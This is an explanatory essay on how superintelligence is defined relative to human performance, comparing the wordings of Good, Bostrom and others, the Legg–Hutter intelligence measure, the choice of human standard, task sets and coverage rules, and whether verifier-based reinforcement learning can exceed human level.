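# Defining superintelligence by comparison with the best humans, and whether reinforcement learning with automatic checking can reach it

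## What superintelligence means and why it is defined by human performance

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means an AI system that outperforms the best humans, by some stated margin, on virtually all intellectual tasks. The definition compares the system's performance with that of people, rather than listing required components or setting a fixed score. In 1951 Alan Turing worried that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than its makers, as Wilks recalled in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019). For decades the question was discussed largely in philosophy and science fiction, but it has since reached politics. Late in 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Such a ban would need a definition that a court could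 apply.

The US government now uses "Super Intelligence" as its term for AI in general. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to use it in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order sets no threshold of ability. Giella reports that it keeps the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. That definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. The president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The AI topic page of NIST, the federal standards agency, last changed the day after the signing. It is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017)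 but links to an "AI Risk Management Framework". The order does not affect the comparative definition, which is some sixty years old.

### How the wording changed

That definition comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) described a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good used the definition to argue that such a machine could lead to an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and so on. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

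The definition is stronger than the argument needs in one respect and too weak in another. An intelligence explosion requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines, whether or not it can also write sonnets or calm a frightened child. But the definition compares the machine with "any man", meaning one person, and people build computers in teams. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, put the number of engineers behind a new chip at about 400. A machine could outperform each of them individually and still do worse than all 400 working together. Many copies of the machine might match the team, but that is a further assumption.

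Bostrom's paper uses the modern term and defines a superintelligence more carefully, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom's "practically every" replaces Good's "all", so a machine can still qualify if people outperform it in one minor field. The fields Bostrom names include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a system that is brilliant at mathematics but has very poor social skills does not qualify. The paper leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious and what it is made of (a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue).

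Bostrom does not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, although they do things that no individual can. They are not intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than one brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Under the 1998 wording, a machine can be a superintelligence without outperforming such a group, because the definition compares it with individual brains.

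In an explanatory note circulated in August of the same year, *FAQ*, Bostrom (1998) replaced the paper's "much smarter than" with "greatly outperforms". Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, kept the newer verb and wrote that a superintelligence "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". An examiner needs only a task and a way of scoring it to show that one mind outperforms another, but needs a measure of intelligence to show that it is smarter. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, later explained that they preferred a behavioural definition for a survey of experts because it is unclear whether intelligence can be measured at all, or compared as "more" or "less" along a single dimension.

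The most widely quoted wording comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Müller and Bostrom give it, a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This drops the word "best" from the 1998 wording, so "humans" could mean an ordinary adult, every living person, or humanity working together, which are very different standards. A system that is far better than an ordinary adult at everything, yet loses to the leading specialist in each field, would meet the most lenient reading of the 2014 wording but fail the 1998 wording in every field.

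Bostrom probably did not mean to lower the standard. Wilks quotes another formulation from the book, in which superintelligences "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". This version keeps "best" and fixes the date of the comparison with "current", but "many" is much weaker than "virtually all". The expert survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 instead describes machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". Within a few years, Bostrom had therefore put his name to three definitions, and a single machine could meet some of them but not others. He offered the book's definition only tentatively, which is reasonable in a philosophical discussion, but a regulator who copied one of these definitions into a statute would be adopting a threshold that nobody had quite decided on.

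### Narrow ability, general ability and AGI

A chess engine has a narrow ability. It beats every human player but can do nothing else. A general assistant, such as the language models people use through ChatGPT or Claude, may well lose to the engine at chess, but it can summarise a lease, find the bug in a spreadsheet formula and suggest what to cook. Wilks points out that Bostrom's definition has to mention many domains because computers have long outperformed people at arithmetic and chess, and no one wants to call a pocket calculator superintelligent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold for the same reason, since they surpass people only at the game of Go and at predicting the shapes of proteins.

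Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the milestone below superintelligence, an AI system about as able as a human across most intellectual tasks. Genewein and colleagues use the median human as the standard, a level they borrow from Levels of AGI, a five-step scale that Morris and colleagues published in 2024. They place superintelligence far higher, above large groups of experts. They acknowledge that this leaves a wide gap, and that a system matching human experts across a broad set of tasks, without surpassing them, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, since no person is an expert at everything.

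By December 2026, the strongest AI systems are general assistants with very uneven, or "jagged", abilities. They are far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. Genewein and colleagues list achievements such as a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers, the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft patches. But they judge that current models are not yet general enough to count as AGI. They conclude that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, because a system's weakest abilities keep it from qualifying as AGI.

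### People as the yardstick and as the example

Superintelligence is defined by comparison with humans mainly because they are the only known example of general intelligence. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that the brain is "the one physical system already known to be capable of general intelligence", so human performance is the only available measure of how well a general intelligence can do a task. He also argued that humanity owes its position on Earth to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth, so a machine that surpasses the best human brains has overtaken people in the ability that gave them that position.

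A definition without humans does exist. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to score a system by its average performance over every task that a computer could pose:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the system under test, $\mu$ runs over all computable tasks, and $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the system's expected score on task $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the task, so simpler tasks carry more weight. The formula does not depend on human performance, and it puts all possible systems on one continuous scale. But nobody can evaluate it, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no algorithm can compute $K$ for every task.

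Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, use the score as a formal basis for their discussion but say they do not mean it literally. They define AGI and ASI by comparison with the median human and the group of experts. They also consider the objection that "all computable tasks" is far too broad a class because it includes endless puzzles no one would ever care about. They suggest restricting the sum to tasks of current and future human interest. That may be sensible, but the choice of tasks would then depend on people, even though the scoring does not.

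The definition uses human performance as a standard for comparison, whereas AI training has mostly used it as an example to copy. A language model starts by learning to predict text that people wrote. It scores best when it continues a passage the way the human author did, even if that means repeating a mistake instead of correcting it. A model can learn an enormous amount this way, and can combine the knowledge of many more authors than anyone could read, but the scoring doesn't reward it for giving a better answer than the human one.

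In reinforcement learning (RL), the system instead tries actions and receives a score for them, called a reward. Training then adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. For some tasks, the score can come from a verifier, a program that automatically checks whether an answer is right. Examples include test suites for software, proof checkers for mathematics, and programs that apply the rules of chess to a finished game. Verifiers appeal to anyone who hopes to get past human level because the score does not depend on a human example. A proof checker accepts a valid proof whether or not any mathematician could have found it. The system can therefore keep earning rewards for better answers after there is no one left to imitate. Genewein and colleagues mention a related attraction: systems that learn from data they generate themselves, in simulation or in the real world, could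 keep improving after developers run out of other good data.

But removing a limit on performance does not by itself give a system a way to improve. The system needs a verifier, and it has to produce some right answers before the reward can make them more likely. Bostrom's 1998 list includes general wisdom and social skills, which no one can check exactly and automatically, and scientific creativity, which can be checked that way only in some areas. Training on verifiable tasks therefore leads to superintelligence, on anything like Bostrom's definition, only if the gains spread well beyond those tasks.

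### Four choices in every definition

However superintelligence is reached, someone has to judge when a machine has reached it. Definitions since 1965 differ on four points, and if a definition omits any of them, whoever applies it has to decide that point.

One is the *human standard*: the person or group that the machine has to beat, with the tools and time they are allowed. Even the modest end of the range causes trouble. Müller and Bostrom asked their experts about machines that could do most jobs "at least as well as a typical human", and one expert wrote back that they could not say what a typical human is. (They did answer in the end.)

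The definitions also differ in their *task set*, the list or class of tasks used for the comparison. Good used intellectual activities, Bostrom used fields and later domains, and the survey used professions. The choice affects what gets tested. Most people who are good at comforting a friend or learning a language don't do it for a living, so a test built on professions may leave those skills out.

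*Coverage* is the share of the task set on which the machine must win, and a short phrase can leave it ambiguous. Müller and Bostrom regretted not explaining "most professions", which could mean most of the entries in a list of occupations or the occupations in which most people work. A machine might master 400 of 500 occupations and miss the handful that employ half the workforce.

The *margin* is how much better than the human standard the machine must be. Most definitions express it only with an adverb. Using a number can be worse. In a passage quoted by Giella, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, writes of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", but there is no unit for checking that claim. A measurable margin can also mislead. IBM's Watson beat its human opponents on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but Wilks attributes its success largely to the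 fact that it had no human delay in pressing the button.

| Wording | Human standard | Task set | Coverage | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | any person, however clever | intellectual activities | all | "far surpass" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | the best human brains | fields, including wisdom and social skills | practically every | "much smarter" |
| Bostrom, 2009 | the best human brains | significant cognitive domains | every | "vastly outperforms" |
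| Bostrom's 2014 book, in Müller and Bostrom | "humans", unspecified | domains of interest | virtually all | "greatly exceeds" |
| Expert survey by Müller and Bostrom | every human | professions | most | "greatly surpasses" |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | large groups of human experts | tasks and domains of human activity | virtually all | better, and ten or more times faster |

The four choices also affect one another. If coverage is "all" and the standard is the best human, falling short in one field can keep a machine from qualifying indefinitely, however far ahead it is elsewhere. The same machine may qualify years earlier if coverage is "most", because its remaining weaknesses no longer count. For systems as uneven as those of 2026, the choice of coverage matters more than any adverb in the margin column, and its importance grows as the human standard rises.

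## Which humans the machine has to beat

The lowest human standard in common use is the median adult. It is easy to apply, since an examiner can test a few hundred ordinary people and take the middle score, and it suits AGI, which is about ordinary human ability. On specialist work, though, the median adult scores close to zero. The online essay *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives the example of CheXNet, a 2017 program that detects pneumonia. Its developers compared it with four radiologists, and it beat three of them. Fewer than 1% of people are radiologists, so the program was better than 99% of humanity but only about 75% of radiologists, and a patient would care about the second figure.

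*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades a system on each task against adults who already have the skill. It would compare a system's English writing, for instance, only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. An "Emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled human or somewhat better. "Competent" requires the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th. "Superhuman" means outperforming all humans, and a general system at that level is a superintelligence. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, so an Expert system can still be weak at a few things.

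Researchers can easily lose track of which humans they are comparing a machine with. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but their own scale calls for a comparison with people who have learned to draw. Genewein and colleagues treat "median human" and Competent as the same level. The two are nearly the same for holding a conversation, but not for programming, because the median programmer can write a computer program and the median human cannot.

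### The best all-rounder and the champion of each field

"Better than the best human" has two meanings, and they can give opposite verdicts on the same machine. One compares the machine with whichever single person has the best overall record. The other compares it, field by field, with that field's champion. Suppose an examiner scores five people and a machine out of 100 in four fields (the numbers are invented):

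| | Mathematics | Programming | Fiction | Negotiation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | **96** | 60 | 40 | 44 | 60 |
| Programmer | 70 | **95** | 35 | 40 | 60 |
| Novelist | 30 | 25 | **97** | 68 | 55 |
| Diplomat | 35 | 30 | 60 | **95** | 55 |
| All-rounder | 75 | 75 | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| Machine | 90 | 91 | 85 | 82 | 87 |

The machine's average score is 12 points above the best person's, but in each field at least one person scores higher than the machine. Changing how much each field counts does little to help the humans. The novelist overtakes the machine only if fiction makes up about 80% of the total and the other three fields split the rest equally.

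A person's overall record across fields is the natural test if the worry is a single agent that has to plan, persuade and calculate all at once, because one person cannot draw on a colleague's abilities partway through. Comparing the machine with the champion in each field fits the way people buy intellectual work. Someone who needs a proof hires a mathematician and does not care how well the mathematician writes novels, so as long as the champions are ahead, the best available work in every field is still human.

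The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines ASI as "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets nearly the same bar for "full" AGI, which must perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, something no human can do. Superintelligence must then exceed the combined expertise of humanity. A forecast of AGI or superintelligence therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies which humans the machine has to beat.

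Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he describes it as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", and lists biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. This could mean smarter than one laureate tested in all those fields, which is not very demanding, since a prizewinning chemist may write bad novels. Or it could mean smarter than someone of Nobel standard in each field, which is close to the champion standard, though programming, mathematics and engineering have no Nobel Prize. His examples, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels, suggest the stricter reading.

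The rest of the definition raises the standard from one prizewinner to something no individual could compete with. The system can use everything available to a person working at a computer, with more skill than the most capable humans. It works alone for hours, days or weeks at a time. It runs at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, in millions of copies that can work separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

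### How the standard rises with the size of the pool

Even when a definition clearly asks for the champion, it has to say champion of whom. The best of a million people is usually better than the best of a hundred, even if the two groups have the same average, because the larger group has more chances to contain someone extraordinary. If skill follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the expected lead of the best person over the average depends only on the number of people, $n$. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for that lead, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread around an average:

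$$E(n)\approx\bigl(0.2069\,\ln(\ln n)+0.942\bigr)^4$$

For 100 people, $\ln n$ is 4.605 and $\ln(\ln n)$ is 1.527. The bracketed term is 1.258, and its fourth power is 2.50. The same steps give 3.86 for 10,000 people and 4.87 for a million.

A percentile stays where it is as the pool grows, whereas "100% of humans" keeps moving up. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the upper levels of Morris and colleagues stand as follows:

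| Standard | Standard deviations above the average skilled adult |
|---|---|
| Competent (50th percentile) | 0 |
| Expert (90th percentile) | 1.3 |
| Exceptional (99th percentile) | 2.3 |
| Superhuman, 100 skilled people | 2.5 |
| Superhuman, 10,000 skilled people | 3.9 |
| Superhuman, 1,000,000 skilled people | 4.9 |

The step from Exceptional to Superhuman is small in a field with a hundred practitioners, but in a field with a million it is larger than the step from Competent to Exceptional. Beating the world's best chess player is therefore much harder than beating the leading authority on a dead language that thirty people can read, but a definition based on champions counts the two wins equally.

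*Why are (the best) women so good at chess?* (Bilalić, Smallbone and colleagues, 2009) compared the ratings of the 100 best male and 100 best female players in Germany. The men were stronger, but far more men play, and the difference in numbers alone predicted 96% of the rating gap.

The bell curve is only a rough guide to the very best performers. *Playing off the curve*, a study of skill acquisition in chess, reports that the German federation's database holds over 124,000 players with an average rating of 1387 and a standard deviation of 389. On a bell curve, the best of 124,000 people would be 4.4 standard deviations above the average, with a rating of about 3,110. *Superhuman isn't well specified* lists the best human player in the world at 2837 on a roughly comparable scale, well below that prediction. When researchers count output instead, the curve underestimates the best performers.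 O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, tested the bell-curve assumption on 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and found that a few stars produce far more than it predicts. *A Dynamic Network Model to Explain the Development of Excellent Human Performance* likewise reports strongly skewed output in science, sport, literature and music, with the most productive people ahead by orders of magnitude. A human standard set in standard deviations would be too high for chess and too low for publication counts, so it is safer to name the pool of people being compared, for example everyone who currently holds a tournament rating.

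The word "currently" also matters. *Superhuman isn't well specified* describes a single brilliant radiologist who still slightly outperforms the AI, and raises the question of whether the AI becomes superhuman when that radiologist retires or dies. If the comparison includes only living practitioners, the AI does become superhuman, even though it hasn't improved.

The pool calculation also shows how far apart the all-rounder and the champions can be. Suppose there are a million people and 25 fields, and skill in one field is unrelated to skill in another. The spread of people's averages is a fifth as wide as the spread within one field, because the square root of 25 is 5. The best all-rounder's average is about 1 standard deviation above the mean, compared with 4.9 for each champion. Skills tend to go together, but even with a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of fields, the all-rounder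 reaches only about 2.8. Adding more fields makes the overall standard easier for a machine to beat, because no one has time to master them all. General assistants do best by this standard because they have at least some ability in almost every subject.

Some writers start from the machine's performance and ask how rare a person would have to be to match it. *What AI scores while we can still keep score*, a 2026 LessWrong post, does this for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. About one American in eight million gets a perfect score, which corresponds to an IQ of 177 on the bell curve. AI systems got perfect scores in July 2026. But a perfect score gives only a lower bound on the machine's ability, because the contest has no harder problems. Most teenagers also never enter, so the rarity of a perfect score partly reflects who takes up competitive mathematics.

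### Organisations of experts

People do much of their hardest intellectual work in groups, and a machine that can run as millions of copies is hardly an individual either. Genewein and colleagues set the standard above large groups of experts, so they don't have to decide whether those copies are one system or many. They judge a group by the best that a large, well-coordinated body of people, recruited from the whole human population, could hypothetically achieve. Committees often do worse than their best member, so if the group's ablest member would do better alone, that person's performance is the standard.

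The proposed standard compares the machine with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and "cultural artifacts" of 2010, such as its textbooks. Such a group is roughly the size of a research field or a large corporation. A superintelligence has to outperform groups like this reliably and finish at least ten times faster, in about a year or less.

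The standard has a date because human ability depends on tools. People with better computers and textbooks can do more, so a standard without a date rises every year. Without a date, people could eventually match a superintelligence at anything by first building one and then giving it the task, and no machine could ever qualify. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years with 2010 technology would be too little time to build one. This has some historical support, because AI researchers had the actual decade from 2010, with hardware that kept improving, and ended it with GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluent paragraphs but often got simple multiplication wrong. However, a fixed date becomes less useful over time. A machine that beats the experts of 2010 may not beat a company in 2040, and a regulator would probably care more about the company.

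Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" test, which counts a system as a superintelligence if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. They decided against it for two reasons. It could set the threshold much higher, because people may keep finding ways to extend their own abilities with AI long after AI has passed the 2010 experts. The name is also misleading, because even if people could add no intellectual work, someone would still have to put the system to uses that people find worthwhile.

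Nobody can run the 2010 comparison, because it would mean assembling 20,000 experts and taking away every tool invented since. An examiner has to estimate what such a group would have done, and the best evidence is what whole fields have tried and failed to do. The achievements that Genewein and colleagues list include an AI-built proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow under an outside force. Mathematicians had studied these equations for generations, but in small groups and on questions of their own choosing. Solving a problem they left open is therefore weaker evidence than beating 20,000 people organised around it.

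A more testable group standard appears on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. It requires the machine's estimates to be "epistemically efficient" relative to every human and human group, meaning that nobody can predict the direction of the machine's errors. Its estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun can be wrong, but the machine fails if astronomers can correctly predict that the estimate will be about 10% too low. Critics can try this with any existing group instead of having to imagine one. The test covers only estimates, so it leaves out abilities such as writing novels and negotiating.

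### Experts who use AI

By 2026 many experts do their work with AI, so comparing a machine with unaided experts makes it look better than it would against experts who use AI. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in the comparison should have tools, including AI tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. They argue that the useful comparison for a self-driving car may be a driver with modern safety aids, since that is what the car would replace.

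OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested standards of both kinds. In September 2025 he told the newspaper *Die Welt* that AI would start to feel like superintelligence when it made "scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own" (Fortune, 2025). In December he suggested a stricter standard, under which a superintelligence does a better job as US president, head of a major company or head of a very large laboratory than any person can "even with the assistance of AI" (Windows Central, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*). A machine could meet the September standard years before the December one, because the September standard compares it with people working without AI.

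Taken literally, the December version may be impossible to meet. A person with access to the machine can always hand in the machine's own answer, so the pair should do at least as well as the machine alone. The machine can win only if the person overrules it and makes the answer worse. People do sometimes overrule good advice, but then the test measures that tendency. The obsolescence test that Genewein and colleagues rejected requires only a draw, which is the best result a machine can get against people who use it sensibly. Altman's version becomes workable if the people get an earlier AI, such as the best model on sale a year before. This is the same remedy as fixing the technology at 2010, but with a later date.

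*What AI scores while we can still keep score* describes another way to apply the standard. The machine must write an exam that experts cannot pass even with search engines, spreadsheets and other language models, but whose answers anyone can easily verify once they see them. This alone is too easy, because a program needs no intelligence to scramble a random number with a one-way function and write a question that requires recovering the original, which is practically impossible. The proposal therefore also requires the machine to be able to solve its own exam without the answer key.

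### Time, money and number of attempts

Even when a definition specifies the people and their tools, the result can depend on other conditions, such as the time allowed. In *RE-Bench* (2025), Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, compared AI agents with 61 experts, who made 71 attempts at seven open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with more time still they scored twice as high as the agents. Under a definition with no time limit, either side could have counted as the winner. AI has since improved, and the results collected in Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 97% success on the same tasks.

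Money matters in a similar way. According to *Superhuman isn't well specified*, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark, where the average online worker gets about 64%. But o3 tried each puzzle 1,024 times, at a cost of about $3,000 per puzzle, while a person costs about $5. On an equal budget, o3 would have to beat 600 people who could compare answers. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of between 5 and 13 a year since 2023. At those rates, a $3,000 answer would cost $5 after two and a half to four years, so a cost limit would probably only delay a machine from qualifying.

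Extra attempts can help the humans too. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 contest at MIT in which eight teams of exceptional students and subject experts had four and a half hours to work on 23 hard mathematics problems. They could use the internet but not generative AI. The AI model o4-mini solved five problems (22%), more than the average team (19%). But the best team solved six (26%), and the teams together solved eight (35%). The combined figure counts eight human attempts at each problem and only one by the machine, so a fairer comparison would use the machine's pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts at a problem is correct.

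Giving a model more attempts also has limits. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI concluded after 32 runs of GPT-5 that a good part of the benchmark was still out of reach for the models of the time. It had started from some evidence that the share of problems a model solves at least once grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts. If that trend continued, each doubling of attempts would add about the same amount, and enough attempts would solve everything.

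The number of attempts allowed should depend on the task. If a verifier can pick out the correct answer, as a proof checker can, the number of wrong answers before it hardly matters, and a limit on total cost is enough. A negotiator or a trial lawyer usually gets one attempt, so a machine that takes over the job should get one too.

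## Which tasks count and how many must be won

A definition of superintelligence must specify which tasks the machine has to do better than people, as well as which people to compare it with. The broadest option is every task a computer could pose. Narrower options are the abilities that psychologists test, the work people do for pay, or anything that interests people. Because machines are much better at some tasks than at others, the definition also needs a rule for deciding whether mixed results count as superintelligence.

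### Every task a computer could pose

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their score, defined earlier, covers every environment a computer could simulate. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. The total reward from any environment is at most 1.

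Each environment $\mu$ has the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of its shortest program. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

Under this weighting, a system that excels at only one task scores badly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very high reward at chess, but specifying the rules of chess takes a fairly long program, so chess has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter conclude that a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions led to reward would outscore Deep Blue.

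The weighting also bases almost the whole score on the few environments that need programs of 100 bits or fewer, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out. Almost all environments, presumably including running a company, need longer programs and so hardly affect the score.

A more serious objection is that the length of a program depends on the *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs it. Switching machines changes $K$ by at most the length of a translator between them. This difference is harmless for many purposes, but an environment's weight depends exponentially on $K$, so a 20-bit translator can change the weight by a factor of about a million.

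In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the choice of reference machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on its first action. In one of their constructions, a single environment has 99.9% of the weight, and the agent's first action there brings either full reward forever or none at all. Every agent therefore scores above 0.999 or below 0.001. If the rewarded action is to do nothing, an agent that never does anything gets a nearly perfect score. The other environments keep a thousandth of their old weight, which corresponds to a translator between the machines only about 10 bits long. Even AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to zero on another.

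Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged this dependence on the reference machine in 2007. They suggested allowing only simple machines, and expected the choice among those to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness (2011) tried this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, testing agents on random programs for one very simple machine. Minor changes to the machine left the results qualitatively the same, though they call this a single data point. Nobody has found a uniquely natural reference machine.

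Another reply is that people could agree on a reference machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) takes this view in a related theory of prediction, where the choice matters little once people have agreed on it. Agreement would end the argument, but it would not make the ranking objective, because a different machine can reverse the order of two agents. Changing units of length has no such effect, since the longer of two planks in metres is also the longer in feet.

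Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses a language model as the reference machine. Test-takers see the start of a sequence, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia", and must give the next terms. An item's difficulty is the number of bits the model needs to encode the rule ("Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy"), plus the logarithm of the number of steps needed to apply it. A bare computer would first need a description of the Mediterranean, but a language model already has one. The difficulty scores predicted quite well which items twelve language models would fail, with a correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and success. This is probably the most practical answer to the objection, but the score was meant to avoid using humans as the yardstick, and it still depends on human culture through what people have written.

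### Abilities that psychologists test

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, start from people. They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and take their task set from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of mental abilities based on more than a century of human test results. The map gives them ten domains, each worth 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. They published scores for two models:

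| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

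Hendrycks and colleagues' project page gives no scores for newer models, so the table shows only results from 2025. The zeros for storage mean that neither model could learn something on Monday and still know it on Friday. Developers work around this by giving the model a long transcript to reread, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that last weeks.

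They also say equal weights are only one reasonable choice. If storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would drop to 44%. If the first three domains made up 60% and the other seven shared the rest, it would rise to 74%.

This task set is better for measuring AGI than superintelligence, because a machine that surpassed every champion in all ten domains would score 100%, the same as one that barely matched a well-educated adult.

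### Paid work and everything of human interest

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as outperforming people at "most economically valuable work". An advantage of using paid work is that someone values each task enough to pay for it. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the wording leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. The set of tasks also shrinks as machines improve, because once a machine does a job for almost nothing, few people earn a living from it, and the machine's success at it no longer counts. Some forecasts prevent this by fixing the list of occupations as of a particular date.

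Genewein and colleagues choose the widest set of tasks that still centres on people, "virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity". It includes unpaid work, hobbies and questions that nobody has yet thought to ask. Nobody can list all these tasks, so an examiner has to sample them, and the result depends on how often each kind of task appears in the sample. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that a claim of general ability has no definite meaning until someone specifies the mix of tasks.

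### Average, minimum and coverage

Suppose the examiner has settled on a mix of tasks $D$. For each task $\tau$, let $\Pi(\tau)$ be the machine's lead over the human standard, which is negative if the machine loses. Majumdar gives two ways to combine the results, here in simpler notation:

$$G_{\text{average}}=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D}\,[\Pi(\tau)]$$

$$G_{\text{coverage}}=\sup\{\theta:\ P_{\tau\sim D}(\Pi(\tau)\ge\theta)\ge 1-\delta\}$$

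One rule uses the machine's average lead over the best humans across the tasks. Another uses the largest lead $\theta$ that the machine achieves on at least a share $1-\delta$ of the tasks, where $\delta$ is the share on which it may fall short. The machine passes either rule if the result is above zero. Setting $\delta$ to 0 gives the minimum rule, under which the machine must win every task. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ people and AI, uses the minimum rule to define "supercompetent" as more competent than every human in every productive domain.

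If a machine has the same lead everywhere, the three rules agree. They disagree when its ability is uneven. Suppose a machine beats the champions on 95 of 100 tasks and falls below the median adult on the other five (the scores are invented):

| | 95 strong tasks | 5 weak tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion of each task | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Machine | 98 | 20 | 94.1 |
| Median adult | 50 | 50 | 50 |

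The machine passes on average, since it is 4.1 points ahead of the champions. It also passes a rule that requires 95% coverage, but it fails the minimum rule badly. Both passes are fragile. If its lead on the strong tasks fell from 8 points to 3, it would fail on average. If the weak tasks made up 6% of the mix of tasks instead of 5%, it would fail on coverage. Majumdar proves that, for some machines, arbitrarily small changes in the mix can reverse a judgment that the machine has general ability.

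A machine that is strong at 95 tasks out of 100 can still fail at many projects, even though 95% sounds like "virtually all". Most useful work combines several tasks, and one bad failure can ruin the whole project. If a project needs ten tasks drawn at random, the chance that none of them is a weak one is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. The chance falls to 36% with twenty tasks and 8% with fifty. To get through 95% of ten-task projects, the machine would need to be strong at about 99.5% of tasks.

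Real projects need some tasks more often than others, so it matters which five the machine fails. A machine that can't remember last week's decisions will have trouble with nearly every long project, while one that fails only at five forms of wine tasting will rarely be held back. The phrase "virtually all" also doesn't distinguish a machine that narrowly loses to the champion on those five tasks from one that does worse than an ordinary adult.

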